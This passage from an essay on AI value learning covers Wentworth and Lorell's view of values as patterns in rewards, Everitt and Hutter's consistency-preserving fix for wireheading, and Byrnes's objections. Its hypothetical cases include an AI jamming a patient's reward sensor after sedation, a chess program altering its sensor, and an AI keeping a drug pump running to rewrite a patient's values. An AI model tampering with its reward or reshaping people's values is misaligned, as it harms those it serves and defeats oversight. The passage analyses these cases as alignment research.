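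But explaining away can go too far. In the discussion of the escamoles example, a commenter asked how anyone knows that inborn reactions are not values. The patient's delight in their daughter is probably partly inborn too. If an inborn bond makes the probability of delight 0.95 whether or not the patient values her company, then by the same arithmetic the delight is no evidence that they do, which hardly anyone would accept. People treat an inborn disgust at insects as interference but an inborn love of their children as part of who they are, and that distinction doesn't come from Bayes' theorem.

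### Values as a pattern in the rewards

Beliefs about values also need something real to refer to. Asked about this, Wentworth and Lorell described a program that is certain it is inside the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, but is actually connected to a webcam. It would keep trying to locate the grid's moving patterns, though none exist. People might be equally wrong to think that they have values to discover.

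Wentworth and Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) argues that values are real in the way a fictional character is. Nobody can meet Harry Potter, but readers can learn facts about him and use them to predict the text of the next page, because the books describe him consistently. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that they compress the stream of rewards, meaning that it takes less information to describe the rewards as the output of one consistent set of values than to list them individually.

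Suppose a decoder records whether the patient's signal was high or low on each of 100 evenings. Listing the readings takes 100 bits. The AI also knows which evenings the daughter came. If the signal was high when she came and low when she didn't, with five exceptions, the AI can store that rule and the exceptions instead. There are about 75 million ways to choose five evenings out of 100, so identifying the exceptions takes about 26 bits. Even if the rest of the description takes another 30, the total is only 56. "The patient values her visits" is then a useful summary of a real pattern. If her visits made no difference to the signal, the rule would save nothing.

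This also gives a way to distinguish a change in someone's values from a discovery about them. Someone may think they would do almost anything for power, then find that they can't bear to mistreat other people to get it. If they would have felt this way all along, they have only learned what their values already were. Pregnancy and ageing, by contrast, change people's rewards for a long time, so two sets of values may describe a person's full record of rewards better than one. Wentworth (2025), in *What Is the Alignment Problem*, predicts that discoveries are common and real changes are rare, but notes that this would be hard to check because few people keep track of the difference.

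One critic of the 2024 proposal thought that reward doesn't reveal values a person already had. On this view, someone who tries escamoles learns what escamoles are like rather than what they have always valued. Similarly, a teenager who gives up an ideal has changed, and we don't need to assume a hidden value that stayed the same throughout. This seems right for many teenage ideals, though "I never really wanted that" sometimes seems more accurate.

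The choice of description matters for the rats whose reward for salt changed from negative to positive. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* preferred to say that the rats had always valued keeping their bodies in balance. The reply was that this is correct if one unchanging value describes the rewards better than two values do. But as with the child reaching for a roll, an AI that adopted this description could supply the sodium through a drip instead of providing the broth.

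Another commenter imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a device that could program new ones. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the person would still have stored estimates of what they value and could use them to restore the old signals, as an engineer might rebuild a wiped database from a temporary copy, even though the database is normally the authority. This is a reasonable answer for a person, but the commenter's worry applies strongly to an AI that controls the patient's electrode, because the AI could write the record it is supposed to be learning from.

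### Value reinforcement learning

Wentworth and Lorell trace the idea to a mathematical proposal in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). Wireheading means raising a reward signal by manipulating the signal itself instead of changing what it normally tracks. In Everitt and Hutter's model, an AI takes one action, which leads to a state of the world, *s*. A person judges that state by their true utility function and sends a reward. The AI sees only a reading of that reward, *r*, which may be false if the AI has tampered with the sensor.

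The AI doesn't know the person's utility function, so it gives each candidate *u* a probability, *C*(*u*). After a reading, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem:

*C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) × *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*).

Here *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) is 1 if *u* gives the state a value of *r* and 0 if it doesn't, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the combined probability of all the candidates that do. In other words, the AI discards every candidate that disagrees with the reading. It then values an action *a* by the utility it expects to find once it has seen the reading:

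*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) × *u*(*s*),

where the sum covers every state, reading and candidate. *B* is the AI's forecast of what will happen, including what the sensor will show.

This AI is no safer than one that maximises reward. Once it has seen a reading of *r*, every remaining candidate assigns the state a utility of *r*, so the utility it expects equals the reading it expects. It will therefore still tamper with the sensor, which means that treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself to prevent wireheading.

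Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that loses on purpose and alters its sensor to show that losing is good. In a hospital version, the AI assigns a 2/3 chance that the patient hates being sedated (−1) and a 1/3 chance that they like it (+1). Leaving them awake is worth 0 either way. The AI can predict that if it sedates the patient and jams the sensor at +1, it will conclude that the patient likes sedation, so it gives this plan a value of 1.

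To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only "consistency preserving" actions, those for which

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reading and every state that the action could lead to. The AI's forecast of each reading has to match its belief that the state really deserves that reading.

| Action | Forecast chance of a +1 reading | Chance that the outcome is really worth +1 | Allowed? | Value without the restriction |
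|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the patient awake | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Sedate, with a working sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Sedate, with the sensor jammed at +1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |

The restricted AI leaves the patient awake. More generally, Everitt and Hutter prove that for allowed actions the formula reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*).

The reading no longer appears in the AI's objective, so the AI has no incentive to control it, but it can still learn from it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk, but seeing it should.

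The result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI takes one action and receives one reward.
- *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is working.
- At least one available action passes the test.
- The sensor gives false readings only if the AI deliberately tampers with it.

The proof covers incentives, so it doesn't rule out accidents or tampering by someone else. The test can also miss a false sensor. If the AI thought the patient equally likely to love or hate sedation, a sensor wired backwards would show +1 as often as a working one, so it would pass the test and the AI would learn the opposite of what the patient wants.

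Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, seven possible rewards and four sensor conditions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a sensor that was stuck at the maximum. The restricted AI usually had only working sensors to choose from. To make *B* and *C* agree, the researchers gave the AI two states in which they knew the sensor worked, and it calculated the right probabilities from those.

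This is encouraging because the engineers needed only a couple of trusted examples and no general definition of normal conditions. In a hospital, they might use ordinary days before the patient received a drug as the trusted examples. But the simulated AI started with a list of ten utility functions, and nobody has a list of everything a patient might value. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how well the method works when *B* and *C* agree only roughly.

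Applying the method to brains raises a further problem. An AI that feeds its decoder an old recording has tampered with a sensor, but one that switches on the electrode hasn't, because the decoder correctly reports a real signal in the patient's brain. To forbid the electrode, the engineer has to treat the brain signal itself as a reading of the patient's values, which puts the boundary between values and sensor somewhere inside the patient's head. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the sensor's readings come from a person with a true utility function. If values are only a pattern in the rewards, there is nothing separate from the signal to compare it with.

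### Who decides that a reward is misleading

Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose left half suddenly turns blue. Viewers conclude that the set is faulty, not that half of the object on the screen has turned into a blue square, because they know televisions often fail this way. People likewise know that drugs are a standard way to "hack" the reward stream, so they attribute the rush to the drug instead of concluding that their values have changed.

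Everitt and Hutter considered giving an AI this knowledge as an explicit model of how its readings could go wrong. They thought this would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, but feared that the model would be too hard to specify in most situations. The drug user in Wentworth and Lorell's example relies on such a model. Most people probably get theirs from stories about addicts, which already include the judgement that the addicts' lives went badly. As with the tests for normal conditions, the value judgement is made before the AI measures anything.

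Reward data can't replace that judgement when two models predict the same rewards. Suppose a depressed patient enjoys one visit in five without medicine and four in five with it. The patient may have valued the visits all along while the illness blocked the reward, or may not care much about visits and be getting pleasure from the medicine that has little to do with them. A commenter on the 2024 proposal described a similar case, in which someone loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill. The illness may be distorting the rewards, or the person may value singing only when healthy. The commenter argued that choosing between such descriptions is a judgement call, and that no evidence could ever settle a disagreement about it.

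Choosing the explanation that compresses the data best doesn't help much here either, because "heroin triggers a false reward signal in the patient" and "the patient now values heroin" are both short and predict the same high readings.

Wentworth replied that some uncertainty of this kind is normal in science. If temperature is a variable in a statistical model that generates the speeds of the particles in a gas, someone who measured every speed would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, yet temperature is a useful idea. If two people get the same rewards and disagree about what they value, the difference must be in their prior beliefs, which their brains encode somehow.

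The comparison is logically sound but understates the problem. A temperature estimated from a million independent velocity measurements has a typical error of only about 0.14%. But with the drug in the drip, the patient's belief stays at 0.2 after any number of evenings, so the answer depends entirely on the prior. An AI could perhaps read that prior from the patient's brain, but someone would have to decide that the patient's prior is the right one to use. Wentworth's reply explains why people can disagree about the drug without either of them making an error, but an AI needs more guidance in exactly those cases.

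### Owned and disowned desires

Byrnes objected to the drug example for a different reason. Some people who take a drug say it hacks their reward system, while others say they love it. Byrnes thinks the difference comes from how they feel about being someone who pursues the drug. If both the drug and the thought of being that person seem good, they say "I want this", but if the drug seems good and the thought seems bad, they describe the craving as an intrusion. Psychologists call desires that fit a person's self-image "ego-syntonic" and those that clash with it "ego-dystonic".

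If Byrnes is right, people classify the drug's reward as corrupt because they already dislike seeing themselves as drug users, perhaps for social reasons. Wentworth and Lorell would then be wrong that people first work out that the drug is corrupting their reward and then reject it.

Byrnes gives a milder example of someone whose allergy pill makes them more and more tired. At first the tiredness feels like an obstacle to finishing their work. Eventually they stop resisting, forget about their New Year's resolution and decide they want to go to bed. The pill affects them the same way throughout, but they go from disowning the desire to sleep to seeing it as their own.

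Wentworth and Lorell replied to Byrnes that their model already allows for this. A person's world model includes a model of the person, so the brain can estimate one value for the drug and another for "me taking the drug". Wentworth added in 2025 that the brain expects something truly valuable to be rewarding both in itself and as a thing to pursue. When the two estimates don't match, the brain may infer that something has compromised its rewards, or that the people around it are encouraging the wrong things.

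A mismatch may well be a good warning sign, but it doesn't show which feeling to distrust. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) describes a gay man whose community has taught him to feel ashamed. His situation has the same structure as that of an addict who wants to stop.

| Person | The thing itself | The thought of pursuing it | What most people today would discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addict who wants to stop | Attractive | Shameful | The attraction to the drug |
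| Gay man in a hostile community | Attractive | Shameful | The shame |

Wentworth sides with the man's attraction, and argues that society's messages about what he should want leave him in conflict with himself. That seems right. But an AI that measured only the two feelings couldn't tell him apart from the addict, and one that always trusted a person's self-image would help him suppress his attraction.

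Byrnes also thinks that Wentworth's definition fits the everyday word "desires" better than "values". He bets that someone groaning in bed after the alarm would say that staying there doesn't accord with their values. They still desire to stay, since they aren't lying there by accident. The distinction matters for an AI. If someone's nose itches, Byrnes would accept an AI either scratching it or removing the itch. But he would not want an AI to satisfy people who long for children by removing the longing.

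This exchange led Wentworth to give up the model's claim that decisions depend directly on a person's estimate of their values. People sometimes do things that they know at the time go against their values, so something else must be able to drive their actions.

Byrnes also asked how the brain would mark one variable in its world model as "my values". Wentworth guessed that this part of the brain has a lot of inborn structure, but had "lots of question marks" about it. In Byrnes's account, a learned value function in the striatum drives decisions, and it is separate from the world model, which is in the cortex. A person's idea of their values is distinct from this value function, just as their idea of their arm is distinct from the arm. In a later post, *The Ambiguity of Human Values Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), Wentworth calls Byrnes's arguments "pretty compelling" and says that the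 account isn't fully right yet.

### When a corrupted signal becomes a new value

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell treated a drug rush as a fault in the reward signal. By November 2025, Wentworth was treating heroin as something that can replace a person's values. In the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth says that drugs already let people "overwrite" their values. On this view, people usually have reason to avoid this beforehand, but afterwards they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it.

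The two positions can fit together. A single rush distorts the evidence briefly, like a screen that turns blue for a minute, whereas years of addiction may change the rewards so much that a new set of values describes them best. But then whether the patient's values have changed depends partly on how long the drug use lasts. An AI that gave the patient heroin for a day would have corrupted the evidence, while one that kept the pump running for ten years might have given the patient new values, which it could then serve. Compression can help identify when the values changed, but it gives the AI no reason not to change them.

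The patient's values before the first dose are a reason to leave the pump off, and an AI that acted on its best estimate of them would do so. But that AI would be following the person's initial wishes, which is one of the rules Carroll and colleagues compared, and the same rule would keep someone who is already an addict addicted.

A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggested that people also learn early in life which changes of values are "legal", such as the sexual desire that comes with puberty, and which are "illegal", such as heroin addiction. This fits how people talk, and an AI might be able to learn the distinction from them. But many communities would have classed the gay man's attraction as illegal, so the AI would also need a way to tell when such judgments are wrong.

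### Values from language and from other values

Reward may matter less than any of these accounts assume. One view, which starts from language, is that values are mostly concepts, such as honesty or independence, that people pick up from how others talk. The brain learns these concepts largely by predicting what it will hear and see next, much as a language model does. Reward then attaches good or bad feelings to some of them. This resembles Sotala's proposal that values are concepts with feelings attached, but here most of the concepts come from culture, so reward doesn't have to create them.

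This helps explain how people can care about things that have never rewarded them, such as the rights of strangers. Once people have met their basic needs, they can ask themselves "What should I do?" and act on an answer they learned from others. It also explains why propaganda works. If people constantly hear two ideas together and already like one, they may start to like the other, even when the ideas have no logical connection. An AI that learned values from such associations would also learn the effects of the propaganda.

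The weakness of this view is that people don't absorb everything their culture tells them. In the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Byrnes imagines a 12-year-old girl who rolls her eyes when her parents praise kindness but loves the clothes that older teenagers and celebrities wear. Both ideas come from other people, but she has adopted only the second, because she admires the people it came from. Wentworth agrees that the style is part of her values if she likes it for itself, but not if she mainly wants people to like her. So reward, or something like it, seems to affect which parts of a culture people adopt.

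Another way to go beyond rewards is to derive some values from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx notes that people care about far more than they can ever show through their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that it can, because values have a "generative rational structure", meaning that some follow from others by reasoning. The AI could use Bayesian models of how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour, and infer people's values from their other values as well as from their actions.

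For example, suppose the AI knows that the patient wants their daughter to sleep well before an exam. If it also knows that a late phone call has an even chance of waking her, it can infer that the patient wouldn't want the hospital to ring her at midnight about the breakfast menu. The patient may never have thought about such a call, so there is no choice or signal to observe. The person who values escamoles more after hearing that they are healthy makes the same kind of inference.

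This would help with the strangers and distant futures that a patient never thinks about. But the AI still needs a source for the starting values, and it has to assume that people would accept what follows from them. Hamza, the bird lover who ignores window coatings, for example, might not want an AI to install them for the birds' sake.

These accounts would have an AI look for different things in a brain.

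| Account | What the AI would have to read | What the reading would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as evidence | Rewards, the person's beliefs about what causes them, and the person's prior beliefs about their values | Whose beliefs about the causes to use |
| Owned and disowned desires | Feelings about a thing and about oneself pursuing it | Which feeling to follow when they conflict |
| Language and culture | The person's concepts and the feelings attached to them | Which influences to respect |
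| Values from other values | Some starting values and the beliefs that connect them to new cases | Whether the person would accept the conclusions |

A reward decoder would supply only part of what any of these accounts needs. The rest is mainly beliefs, concepts and feelings about oneself, which are harder to find in a scan than reward but often easier to ask about. For example, a patient who says "ignore what I said last night, that was the morphine" has told the AI which reward to discount and why.
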